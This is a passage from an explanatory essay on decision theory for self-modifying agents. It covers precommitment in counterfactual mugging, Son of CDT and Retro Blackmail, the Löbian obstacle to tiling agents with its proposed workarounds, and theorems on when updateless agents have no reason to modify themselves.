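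Before the toss, however, both want to make sure they will pay. The CDT agent expects the commitment to cause Omega to predict payment, and the EDT agent treats it as evidence that Omega will do so. Either would spend up to $45 on a way to bind its later self. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party that makes refusing more expensive than paying. A $20 penalty would be enough here, since after heads the agent would rather lose $10 than $20.

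CDT and EDT differ on how late the commitment is still worth making. Suppose Omega examines the agent and makes its prediction at dawn, then tosses the coin at noon. At ten o'clock, a CDT agent treats the prediction as fixed. Binding itself now would cost it $10 if the coin lands heads and gain it nothing on tails, an average loss of $5. An EDT agent still values the commitment at $45, because making it is evidence that Omega foresaw it at dawn. The EDT agent wants to bind itself until it sees how the coin landed.

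Here, learning something for free makes an agent worse off. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because the $100 on tails depends on how the agent would have responded to heads. An agent that considers the heads case on its own will refuse to pay, so it will get nothing on tails. If Omega took a binding answer before the toss, an agent following CDT or EDT would agree to pay and could expect $45, instead of the nothing it can expect when it hears the result first.

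An opponent without Omega's perfect foresight can create the same difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low. She may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it reduces her loss to zero, so she shows it. But Bob understands how Alice reasons, so when she hides her card he concludes that it is high, and she loses a dollar. Because Alice is free to act on what she sees, she loses 50 cents on average. If she visibly committed to hiding every card, Bob would always say one half and she would lose 25 cents.

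Whether a commitment is worth making depends on which predictors the agent expects to meet. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a being called No-mega, which rewards agents that would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega pays them $100, and the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. The policy of paying Omega is worth $45 × (1 − p), and the policy of refusing is worth $100 × p. Paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%. An agent that binds itself to pay therefore relies on its prior beliefs about which beings it will meet. If those beliefs are bad, the commitment may be bad too, and the agent's later self will be unable to undo it.

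### Binding and willpower

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two things people might mean by saying an agent can bind itself. One is that the agent has an additional option now that leads to the same outcome as following some plan. The other is that the agent has the willpower to carry out any plan it makes.

A CDT agent cannot do better just by resolving to follow a plan. If the plan agrees with CDT at every step, the agent gets what it would have got without planning, and if the plan violates CDT at some step, an agent that carries it out is no longer following CDT. To do better, the agent needs an option, such as self-modification, that settles the later choice before its successor faces it.

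An agent can want to bind itself even when nobody is trying to predict it. Meacham discusses Satan's Apple, a case from a 2004 paper by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces: a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he has offered them all within two minutes. Eating a piece gives her utility equal to its size. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden and lose 10 units of utility.

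Accepting one more piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, whatever Eve does about the others. If she treats her choices as independent, both CDT and EDT recommend accepting the first piece, and the same reasoning applies to every later piece. She ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing everything. If she could commit at the start to eating only the first ten pieces, she would get about 0.999. The first Eve therefore has good reason to limit the later Eves' choices, even though each of them wants the same things she does and makes no mistake about the piece in front of her.

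Arntzenius et al. blame Eve's inability to bind herself, not the decision theory she follows. Meacham calls the general form of this defence the Binding Principle and argues against it. Both agree that an expected-utility agent that could bind itself would do so in Eve's situation.

### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

A patch for Newcomb's problem deals with only one situation. Soares and Fallenstein ask what general rule a CDT agent would install if it could choose any rule. They answer that an agent modifying itself at time t would make its successor choose, from then on, whatever would have been best according to the causal counterfactuals of time t. The successor always does what the original agent should have programmed it to do at that moment, given everything the programming could still affect.

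People often call this rule Son of CDT. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes a CDT agent that writes such a rule into a new agent it expects to face Newcomb's problem. The result therefore applies to machines an agent builds as well as to changes it makes to itself.

The successor does much better than an ordinary CDT agent, but only where the modification could have had an effect. Suppose the agent modifies itself at noon and later plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent and its copy run the same code in the same circumstances, so they always make the same choice.

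A copy made at one o'clock inherits any change a CDT agent makes to its own code at noon, so at noon the agent expects its modification to determine what both players do. It can give both a rule that cooperates, for a payoff of 2, or leave both with CDT, for a payoff of 1, so it installs the cooperative rule.

Now suppose somebody made the copy at eleven. By noon there are two agents, and each can modify itself. Each assigns a fixed probability p that the other will cooperate, and concludes that cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. Neither modifies itself to cooperate with the other, so both defect and get 1. Each treats the other's choice as independent of its own, even though one cannot cooperate while the other defects.

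In Newcomb's problem, the successor will likewise take one box if the predictor reads its code after noon and both boxes if the predictor read the code at eleven. Waiting won't remove this weakness, because the successor will evaluate any further modification by the same counterfactuals, taken from noon.

Soares and Fallenstein construct the Retro Blackmail problem to show that an agent can't avoid the trouble by modifying itself early enough. A researcher has a copy of an agent's original source code and a virus that would cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. The agent can deactivate the virus by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent has a chance to modify itself after the researcher obtains the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

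An agent that would use this chance to make itself refuse all such demands would be safe, because the researcher could deduce this from the original code and would not release the virus. But a CDT agent reasons that the researcher's forecast depends on the original code, which no modification made now can change. If the virus is coming anyway, refusing will cost $150 million and paying only $100 million. The agent therefore declines the patch, the researcher predicts this and releases the virus, and the agent loses $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that, depending on how one draws the causal graph, the agent might even pay $49 million to avoid being patched.

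An earlier modification wouldn't help, because the original code dates from the agent's creation. Any modification the agent makes comes after that, so a CDT agent will regard it as having no effect on what the original code reveals.

### Can designers leave the repair to the agent?

Soares and Fallenstein raise the objection to their own research that designers needn't work out the right decision theory. If a CDT agent abandons CDT when it foresees losing money by it, designers could build any reasonably capable agent and let it find its own improvements. Soares and Fallenstein accept part of this. They agree that an intelligent system would generally have reasons to improve how it makes decisions, and that a self-modifying agent that started with CDT or EDT could get rid of much of its bad behaviour.

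They reply that the agent will judge each proposed improvement by its current optimisation target. It will get better at hitting that target, but it has no reason to correct a mistake in the target itself, just as an agent with the wrong utility function has no reason to correct its goals.

MacDermott and colleagues distinguish two possible changes to CDT. The first is to choose a whole policy without updating on observations. With this change, an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem even if both boxes are transparent. The second is to treat a decision as fixing the output of every copy of the same procedure, including copies that the agent can't causally affect. An agent with only the first change still defects against its twin, and Soares and Fallenstein show that it still pays in Retro Blackmail. A CDT agent that looks ahead has good reason to make the first change but no reason to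 make the second, which by its own standards assumes connections that don't exist.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The remaining losses arise only when somebody acts on information about the agent from before it modified itself. An agent that modified itself on its first day, and whose original code nobody had kept, might rarely meet such a person. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent's own programmers will know a great deal about how it works, and that they don't need to predict it perfectly. Suppose the agent plays the same Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that will match its choice 90% of the time. Agents that cooperate will average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while agents that defect will average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. So a fairly good predictor is enough to cause these losses, though these examples don't show how often an agent would meet one.

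A causal decision theorist can also object that the argument assumes its conclusion. Soares and Fallenstein call the successor unsatisfactory because it ignores logical connections between itself and earlier copies. If CDT is the correct theory, the successor is right to ignore them. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept that a rational agent may change its rule for future problems and keep following CDT in those already under way; on their view, such an agent needs no further change.

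This is a good objection to the claim that self-modification leaves a CDT agent with a defective theory. It is less useful to designers who hope to avoid choosing a theory, because the theory an agent starts with affects which one it ends up with. For example, an EDT agent might face Retro Blackmail before learning whether the researcher will release the virus. For this agent, installing the patch is strong evidence that the researcher predicted it would do so and will not release the virus. It therefore installs the patch, which a CDT agent would pay to avoid.

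Agents might also change their decision theory without first calculating that the change will benefit them. People sometimes switch sides on Newcomb's problem because an argument persuades them. An agent uncertain about which decision theory is correct might do something similar, and the argument about optimisation targets doesn't directly apply to it. But its designers would have to specify how it should weigh arguments for different theories, so they would still have to do some of the philosophical work they hoped to avoid.

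Designers also cannot simply install a theory that has both changes. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that nobody has a fully satisfactory formal account of what would follow if an algorithm's output were different from its actual output. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn such facts from observation and experiment. They suggest an updateless version of EDT as a probable substitute, since it needs only ordinary conditional probabilities. Its recommendations seem to differ from those of functional decision theory only in problems whose definitions philosophers question, such as the smoking lesion.

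## How trust fails for agents that act only on proofs

A CDT agent has reason to replace its own rule when somebody will predict its choices. If nobody predicts or copies the agent, that reason disappears, and CDT, EDT and UDT recommend the same actions. Trust can still fail, however. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes an agent that cannot approve a successor with the same goal, the same axioms and the same rule for choosing actions. This failure results from the standard of justification the agent requires before it acts.

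### An agent that waits for a proof

The agent reasons in a formal system T, which consists of axioms and rules for drawing conclusions from them. T must be strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The agent carries out an action b only if it has a proof in T of the following statement, abbreviated Safe(b):

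Carrying out b will either achieve the goal or change nothing.

Doing nothing needs no proof, so the agent stands still until it finds one.

Suppose the pump agent's goal is to get through the month without an overflow. One part of its program suggests actions, by guessing if necessary. Another part, the verifier, checks the proof submitted with each action and blocks the action if the proof is invalid. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a successor with the same verifier and a better suggester could find actions that the current agent would never find. Because it would still act only on proof, it is hard to imagine a more trustworthy successor.

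In his announcement of the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky explains why he and Herreshoff chose such a strict standard. An agent may rewrite itself many times, and a small independent risk of catastrophe at each rewrite adds up. If each rewrite has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the agent's goals, the chance that the goals survive 10,000 rewrites is only about 37%. Testing each new version on sample problems would leave such a risk, but a proof doesn't if its axioms are true, because a true axiom is no more likely to fail at the thousandth use than at the first. Yudkowsky suggests this standard only for certain kinds of self-modification, carried out in the highly predictable environment of a computer chip.

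### From "provable" to "true"

Tonight's agent now considers building the successor. It needs a proof that doing so is safe, and because of the Vingean principle it can't get one by listing what the successor will do. It has to argue about all the successor's actions at once:

1. The successor will carry out an action b only if T proves Safe(b). (Tonight's agent can establish this by reading the verifier's code.)
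2. If T proves Safe(b), then Safe(b) is true.
3. So every action the successor carries out will be safe.

A person who trusted T would accept this argument, but the agent must carry it out inside T, and T can't prove the second step.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, gives a simpler example of the same failure. A machine builds an assistant to search for proofs in the system the machine itself uses. The assistant reports that it has proved a statement the machine is waiting to act on. The machine now knows that the statement is provable, but not that it is true. It can only ask for the proof and check it line by line, although it already knows how the check will turn out. The same problem can arise without an assistant. If the machine has a short proof that an enormously long proof exists, it cannot act unless it writes out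 the long one.

### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for "T proves φ" and T ⊢ φ for the claim, made from outside T, that T does prove φ. The missing step has the form □φ → φ. Löb's theorem limits when T can have it:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

So T can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. The demonstration uses three facts about provability in systems like PA:

- If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ, because T can check any particular proof.
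- T ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ), because T knows that its proofs can be chained together.
- T ⊢ □φ → □□φ, because T knows that it can check its own proofs.

It also uses a sentence L that refers to itself. Gödel's methods let us construct L so that T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ). In words, L is "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Now suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ.

1. By the construction of L, T ⊢ L → (□L → φ).
2. T can prove that it proves line 1. Chaining proofs together then gives T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ).
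3. Since T ⊢ □L → □□L, line 2 simplifies to T ⊢ □L → □φ.
4. The supposition turns □φ into φ, so T ⊢ □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T ⊢ L.
6. T can check the proof of L it has just found, so T ⊢ □L. With line 4, this gives T ⊢ φ.

Everything before line 4 holds for any φ whatever, including false ones. The assumption that provability guarantees truth is enough to finish the proof.

If we let φ be "0 = 1", we get a more famous result. The statement □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 then amounts to saying that T is consistent, so if T proved its own consistency it would also prove that 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives as the result that no sufficiently strong mathematical theory can prove its own consistency. (The theory has to be consistent in the first place, since an inconsistent one proves everything.)

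Löb's theorem defeats the pump agent's argument. Let b be the action of opening every floodgate at once, which would be disastrous. To approve the successor this way, tonight's agent would need T to prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b), and the same for every other action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove Safe(b). Either agent could find that proof, and its verifier would approve opening the floodgates. If T proves only true statements, it doesn't prove Safe(b), so it can't prove the general principle that every provably safe action is safe.

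T can prove the step for actions that it already proves safe, but this helps little. Tonight's agent could approve a successor restricted to a list of such actions, but it would still have to vet those actions one by one.

### Each successor gets a weaker system

We could give tonight's agent a stronger system, T+1, which consists of T and the axioms that whatever T proves is true. An agent that uses T+1 can complete the argument for a successor that uses T. It still can't approve a successor that uses T+1, because Löb's theorem applies to T+1 as well. Adding axioms that whatever T+1 proves is true makes a new system, T+2, with the same limitation.

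So the agent can approve successors, but only ones with weaker systems than its own. If the pump agent starts with T+3, it can build a successor that uses T+2, which can build one that uses T+1, which can build one that uses T. That last agent can approve only a successor with a system weaker than T. Starting at a higher level only delays the end. Even an agent whose system contained the axioms of every finite level would have to pick a particular level for its successor, say T+1,000,000, and the levels would then run out after finitely many successors. The same holds for levels beyond the finite ones, because mathematicians number them with ordinals, and every descending sequence of ordinals ends.

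The weaker systems also prove less about matters that have nothing to do with trust. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever order he cuts them in. PA+1 can prove this for hydras of all heights together, while PA can prove it only for each particular height. An agent that uses PA+1 and hands a task to a successor that uses PA may therefore find that the successor can't justify an action the agent could have justified.

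### Two ways around the theorem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways for an agent to approve successors indefinitely without exhausting its axioms. Both depend on a supply of trust that will never run out, although the agent can't prove this.

One construction uses an infinite series of systems, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, all containing T. Tonight's agent uses T₀ and builds a successor that uses T₁, which builds one that uses T₂. In the simplest version, each system has an axiom that whatever the next system proves is true. This version is inconsistent. Any proof of a contradiction in T₀ becomes a proof of a contradiction in T₁ if we raise every index by one, and T₀ can prove this. T₀ can also prove that T₁ is consistent, because it has an axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true. It can therefore prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem a consistent system can't do.

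The repair is to add a condition to each axiom. Tₙ now accepts what Tₙ₊₁ proves provided that the number n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory. Each system can check its own number, and if ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, every number meets the condition. Each agent can therefore approve the next indefinitely, and every agent in the chain trusts at least the base system T. But T₀ can't prove that every number meets the condition, because a system such as PA is too weak to prove that ZF is consistent. The index-raising argument needs that general fact, so it no longer works.

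However, the agent now believes that ZF is inconsistent. T₀ can still prove that the old contradiction would follow if every number passed the test, so it also proves that some number fails. The agent never finds the contradiction it expects, and the chain of successors depends on its never finding one. This is an undesirable design because the agent has to be wrong about set theory in order to trust its successors.

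The other construction, which the draft calls parametric polymorphism, uses a single system for every agent in the chain. It adds to T a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the agent doesn't know, and this axiom for every φ:

κ > 0 → (□φ → φ with κ − 1 in place of κ).

The box now refers to provability in the enlarged system. When the agent learns that its own system proves something about κ, it may conclude that if κ is positive, the same holds for κ − 1. It can't prove that κ is positive, so it never obtains the unrestricted principle that Löb's theorem rules out.

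For example, suppose each pump agent acts only on a proof that its action will prevent an overflow for the next κ days. Tomorrow's agent will have such a proof, so tonight's agent can conclude that tomorrow's action will prevent an overflow for κ − 1 days from then. If tonight's agent can also prove directly that nothing will overflow before tomorrow, it has proved what its own rule requires, that there will be no overflow for κ days. If κ is zero, there is nothing to prove. Tonight's agent can therefore approve a successor that uses the same proof system and the same rule, and that successor can do the same.

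We can also show by induction that the new axioms don't make the system unsound. If κ is 0, they hold trivially, and the system is as sound as T. If they hold when κ is n, then everything the system proves is true when κ is n, which is what the axioms require when κ is n + 1. The axioms therefore hold for every natural number κ. Someone outside the system can read the agents' proofs with κ set to a million and conclude that the reservoir is safe for a million days.

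The agent can't draw this conclusion. It works to keep the reservoir safe for a period whose length it can't know, and it is unclear what believing in such a κ would mean for an agent with real interests in the world. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not present either construction as a design for a real agent. They concede in their abstract that "the underlying puzzles of rational coherence are thus only partially addressed."

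### Changing what counts as permission

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff keep the rule that an agent needs a proof of safety, but change the agent's system so that it can prove more of its successors safe. Weaver instead asks what, besides a proof of a statement, should allow an agent to act on it.

The simplest proposal is to let the machine act on a proof that a statement is provable. This handles the assistant that reports a proof and proofs too long to write out, but Weaver gives two cases it does not solve. In one, the machine proves "either A is true or A is provable" without proving either half. Acting seems justified whichever half holds, but the proposal does not let the machine act.

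In the other, the machine has to prove that a statement holds for every number n. It can prove that each instance is provable, but it can't prove the general statement. No consistent system of the relevant kind can always infer the second from the first. To see why, let the statement about n be "n doesn't encode a proof that 0 = 1". The system can prove that each instance is provable: if n doesn't encode such a proof, a mechanical check shows it, and if n does, the system is inconsistent and proves everything. If it could then infer the general statement, it would have proved its own consistency.

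Under a more generous rule, an action would be permissible if it is safe or if T proves that it is permissible. T can then prove, for every action, that if T proves the action permissible, then it is permissible. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that every action is permissible, even an unsafe one such as opening the floodgates.

Weaver's own solution adds a new predicate, "assertible", which applies to a statement when there is a perfect rational justification for it. This is different from having a proof in a particular formal system. The axioms include that if A then A is assertible, and that if every instance of a general statement is assertible then so is the general statement. Weaver leaves out the converse of the first, that whatever is assertible is true, because accepting it would mean endorsing every justification at once, including those that rely on the principle itself. For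 similar reasons he drops the law of excluded middle (that every statement is either true or false) for statements about assertibility. With either of these added, the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" would lead to trouble.

The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. If a successor using the system proves Safe(b), tonight's agent can conclude that Safe(b) is assertible, and Weaver proposes that this should license the action. The system also handles his two harder cases. The statement "either A is true or A is provable" licenses the action, because A is assertible in either case. If every instance of a general statement is provable, then every instance is assertible, and so is the general statement.

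However, the agent concludes only that the claim "b is safe" is assertible, and it cannot infer from this that b is safe. Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetical axioms are true, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic, never proves that such a statement is assertible, never proves that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on. This gives the designers a good reason to let the agent act on assertibility, if they accept the axioms and can express the agent's safety claims in arithmetic, but the agent itself is still following a rule that somebody else chose.

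### Expected utility in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft

None of this depends on how to treat Newcomb's problem. The agent's rule sets a threshold that an action must pass, and the agent could use any of the three theories to rank the actions that pass. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff nevertheless regarded the choice of rule as unfinished. According to the abstract, the draft contains only "a very crude extension" to probabilistic environments and expected utility, and leaves open the problem of finding a fundamental decision criterion for self-modifying agents that reason with probabilities.

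In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky calls this an even deeper problem than the Löbian obstacle, and he traces it to probabilistic reasoning not being monotonic. A valid proof stays valid when premises are added, but new information can raise or lower a probability. For example, an agent's gauges might make it 98% likely that opening a sluice is safe, until the agent learns that one gauge sticks and the probability drops to 60%. A verifier can approve a proof by checking only the proof, but it can't approve an estimate that way, because the estimate may be badly wrong due to something it leaves out. The division between suggester and verifier, on which the design relies, therefore doesn't carry over to expected-utility agents.

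An agent with limited computing power can also rarely prove that its action is the best one available. If it instead accepts any action that is good enough, it may approve a successor that does no better than the minimum. Yudkowsky also considers a rule from Jürgen Schmidhuber, under which a program rewrites itself once it proves that rewriting is better than continuing to search, but he finds the rule underspecified.

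A commenter on the announcement doubted the value of the exercise, because there are countless ways to model a self-modifying agent and no particular reason to expect this one to resemble anything people build. Yudkowsky agreed that the model was far from realistic, but he compared it to working out how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Knowing how to do that wouldn't be enough to build Deep Blue, but someone who couldn't work it out would be confused about chess. This is a fair defence of studying the problem, but it gives no reason to think that an agent built on other principles would face the same obstacle.

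### Is this a problem of logic alone?

The Löbian obstacle depends on a decision rule as well as on Löb's theorem. The theorem is about what T can prove, and by itself it doesn't require an agent to refuse anything. The refusal also depends on the rule "act only on proof", which is a decision criterion because it determines which actions an agent may take, given what it has established.

An expected-utility agent doesn't follow the rule of acting only on proofs. Suppose the successor will prevent an overflow on each of the next 100 days if T's proofs about sluices are correct, while leaving the pumps idle will prevent one on only 40. Tonight's agent is 99.9% confident that the proofs are correct. Even if it assumes that the successor will fail every day if they are wrong, it expects building the successor to prevent overflows on 99.9 days, compared with 40 for leaving the pumps idle. CDT,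 EDT and UDT all recommend building it. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because being 99.9% confident in T is different from proving in T that T is right.

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. A natural probabilistic version would be that if a system can prove "if I give φ a probability of at least 90%, then φ", then it can prove φ. If a theorem like this held, a system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities, might be unable to regard its own confidence as a sign of truth.

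Letting φ be the contradiction "0 = 1" is enough to refute this version. A reasonable system can prove that 0 ≠ 1, and can also prove that it gives this statement a probability close to 1. If it knows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that it gives "0 = 1" a probability well below 90%. It can therefore prove the conditional "if I give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 90%, then 0 = 1", because it can prove that the condition is false. But it doesn't prove that 0 = 1. A proof-based system can't use the same argument, because it would have to prove that it never proves a contradiction.

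The usual derivation of Löb's theorem also fails for a probabilistic system that has only approximate information about its own probabilities. The derivation requires □φ → □□φ, meaning that if T proves φ, then T also proves that it proves φ. A probabilistic system that gives L a probability of at least 0.9 may be able to assign near-certainty only to the statement that it gives L at least 0.9 − ε, for some small ε > 0. The derivation fails for any such ε, however small.

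So an agent that replaces proof with probability escapes this particular theorem. Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, gives this as one reason he lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough, and that their solutions look much less suspicious. He also considers maximising expected value a better account of how agents behave. And he would rather prove safety properties of a whole system, including that those properties tile, than have the system prove a safety condition for each action. He thinks the assumptions should be as reasonable as possible, and that one should examine what happens when they aren't exactly true. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, though he hopes that a related result, Payor's lemma, can replace it there.

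These are good reasons for changing the subject of the research, and the artificial beliefs about ZF and κ support them. But abandoning the proof rule lets risk accumulate. An agent that is 99.9% confident in its successor will hand over control, and if each handover carries an independent 0.1% risk of failure, about 63% of chains will have failed after 1,000 handovers. Yudkowsky wanted proofs to prevent this accumulation. An expected-utility agent may still be right to accept the risk if the alternative is idle pumps.

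The conditional about "0 = 1" in Armstrong's observation is provable because its condition is never met. Nothing follows from it about a successor that uses reasoning tonight's agent can't reproduce and becomes 90% confident that opening a sluice is safe. To trust that successor, tonight's agent needs something like the reflection principle, so that it would become about as confident itself on learning of the successor's confidence. The failure of Löb's theorem removes one reason to think such trust is impossible, but it doesn't show that an agent that must compute its beliefs could have it.

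Yudkowsky had already given a similar warning about a method he developed with Paul Christiano and others for assigning probabilities to logical statements. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), he wrote that the work didn't resolve the Löbian obstacle. For that, he wanted a version that a computer could run and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it. Demski and colleagues likewise point out that Armstrong did not prove that any probabilistic agent trusts its successors. They do prove this for expected-utility agents, but only with further assumptions about the environment and about how the agent regards its own choices.

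## Theorems on when updateless agents have no reason to modify themselves

Unlike CDT and EDT agents, a UDT agent should intuitively have no reason to bind its successors. When Demski and colleagues wrote *Understanding Trust*, they knew of no published theorem that proved this. They offer several such theorems, which they call mathematical sketches. They start with idealised agents because that is the easiest case, and they say that such theorems are still far from providing much practical advice.

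### A description of an agent that can edit itself

In the formal model, a policy-point is a pair of one observation and one action. A policy π is a set of policy-points with exactly one for each observation o. Each self-modifying action has a list of policy-points that it forces into the policy.

For every action that modifies the agent, there is also another action that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot that can alter its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so, and no observer could tell the difference.

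The doubles let us translate any policy that involves self-modification into one that doesn't. Suppose the pump agent's policy has these two entries:

- In the evening, install a patch that forces "if the inflow gauge shows zero, wait an hour".
- If the inflow gauge shows zero, start pump two.

The patch will overwrite the second entry before the agent ever uses it. An agent with the following policy would therefore behave in the same way:

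- In the evening, pretend to install the patch.
- If the inflow gauge shows zero, wait an hour.

Demski and colleagues call the translated version the effective policy. If a patch forces the agent to install another patch, we repeat the translation until no patches remain.

The translation has to finish and give only one answer, which limits the decision problems that the model can describe. Two edits can't keep overwriting each other, and an edit can't change an action that the agent has already taken. Every edit must also be certain to work, and what it changes can't depend on the current policy. The model lists the entries that each edit changes. A real agent would have to work these out itself, because it would edit its source code, where one altered line might affect thousands of entries.

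### Choosing one action or a whole policy

Wei Dai's original proposal of 2009, now known as UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. In 2010 he proposed UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy together. If u is the agent's utility and E is an expected value calculated from its prior, the two rules are:

- UDT 1.0: after observing o, take the action a that maximises E(u | π∗(o) = a).
- UDT 1.1: follow the policy π that maximises E(u | π∗ = π).

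The symbol π∗ is the agent's own name for the policy it actually follows, so the condition π∗(o) = a means "when I observe o, I do a". An agent that hasn't yet worked out its policy can consider this condition for several different actions, even though it will take only one. π∗ appears on both sides of the definitions, but a program can avoid circularity by containing a description of itself.

Both rules treat the agent's choice as evidence, so they are updateless versions of EDT. According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), every updateful theory has an updateless version, and we could define an updateless CDT as well. Demski and colleagues prefer to leave causality out of the formalism.

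In counterfactual mugging, UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 both pay Omega, because paying has an expected value of $45 under the prior. They can differ when the agent makes several choices and the value of one depends on the others.

### A proof for agents that choose everything at once

No decision theory is stable in every possible environment. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes a "mind police" case in which Omega destroys every agent that it judges to be using a certain decision theory. An agent with that theory has a reason to abandon it before Omega arrives, however well the theory chooses actions. We could invent a similar Omega for any other theory.

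A theorem about tiling therefore needs a fairness assumption. Demski and colleagues take the idea from Yudkowsky, who holds that a fair problem doesn't punish an agent for its "ritual of cognition", meaning the details of how it thinks. It is fair to punish agents for walking east, since any agent can walk another way. It is unfair to punish them for being written in C++ and not in Python. The first formal version is called Policy Fairness:

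If two policies have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility.

Theorem 1 states that under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. The proof starts by translating any self-modifying policy into its effective policy, which contains no self-modification. Translating it again leaves it unchanged, so the original and translated policies have the same effective policy and, by Policy Fairness, the same expected utility. UDT 1.1 might still modify itself when there is a tie, but it would expect to lose nothing by doing so.

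The argument closely resembles the one Everitt and colleagues use for agents that could change their goals. But their assumption of modification-independence excludes predictors that examine the agent's code, while Policy Fairness allows them as long as they respond only to what the code would make the agent do. For example, Policy Fairness allows Omega to pay an agent because the agent would have handed over $10 in a situation that never came about, but doesn't allow Omega to pay more to agents that reached this policy by modifying themselves.

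Newcomb's problem shows that an agent can have a reason to modify itself even in a fair problem, if it uses the wrong decision theory. If the predictor has yet to read the code, a CDT agent that installs the one-boxing patch has the same expected payoff as an agent that would take one box anyway, so the problem satisfies Policy Fairness. The CDT agent still wants the patch, but a UDT 1.1 agent can choose a policy of taking one box without it, and so gains nothing by installing it.

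Demski and colleagues don't find Theorem 1 very satisfying, because a single calculation settles the whole policy. The agent at one decision point therefore never has to trust itself at another. Even if it repeats the calculation each morning, it gets the same policy and doesn't need to reason about what another version of itself might do.

Such a calculation is also unrealistic. An agent with 100 possible observations and two actions for each would have to compare 2¹⁰⁰ policies, which is more than 10³⁰. An agent that could do this in advance would know everything its successor was going to do, so the difficulty that the Vingean principle describes doesn't arise in the theorem. Demski and Garrabrant add that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. An agent that is part of its environment must be able to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self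 didn't know enough to decide everything.

UDT 1.0 is more promising here. It considers one policy-point at a time and may be uncertain about how it will choose the others. However, this uncertainty can give it a reason to distrust itself.

### The red and green buttons

Dai found that UDT 1.0 fails in problems where an agent has to coordinate with itself. In one example, an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or green button. The experimenter then erases the agent's memory of the press, tells it that this is the second time and asks it to choose again. The agent receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing if it presses one of each. It knows these rules both times.

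Let r be the probability the agent assigns to its other press being red, and suppose it treats this probability as independent of what it does now. Pressing green is worth (1 − r) × $10 and pressing red is worth r × $5, so red is better whenever r is greater than 2/3. If r is 0.8, for example, red is worth $4 and green only $2. An agent that has this belief on both occasions will press red twice and receive $5, when it could have had $10.

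UDT 1.1 avoids the mistake by comparing the four possible policies. Pressing green twice is worth $10, pressing red twice is worth $5, and the two policies that press one of each are worth nothing.

Suppose the UDT 1.0 agent can, at its first press, install an edit that forces the second press to be green. Pressing green and installing the edit is worth $10. Without the edit, the agent can expect at most $4 when r is 0.8, so it would pay up to $6 for the edit. It distrusts its successor even though they have the same aims and decision theory, and nobody is trying to predict either of them.

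The distrust depends on what the agent believes about itself. If it thought there was an 80% chance that its other press would match this one, green would be worth $8 and red $4, and it would press green. It would also press green if the experimenter didn't say which press was the second, because the two occasions would then count as the same observation and a single policy-point would determine both presses.

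*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes a similar difficulty as a game between instances of an agent at different times, and gives an example of a self-punishing pattern that is stable. Pressing red twice is stable in the same way. Changing only one press would reduce the payment from $5 to nothing, so neither instance has a reason to change if it expects the other to press red.

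### Assuming that the agent coordinates with itself

To prove that UDT 1.0 trusts its successors, we have to exclude problems like this one. Demski and colleagues first do so with an assumption they call Policy Coordination. It compares the agent's actual policy π∗ with any other policy π:

If π is at least as good as π∗ overall, then for every observation, π's action looks at least as good as π∗'s.

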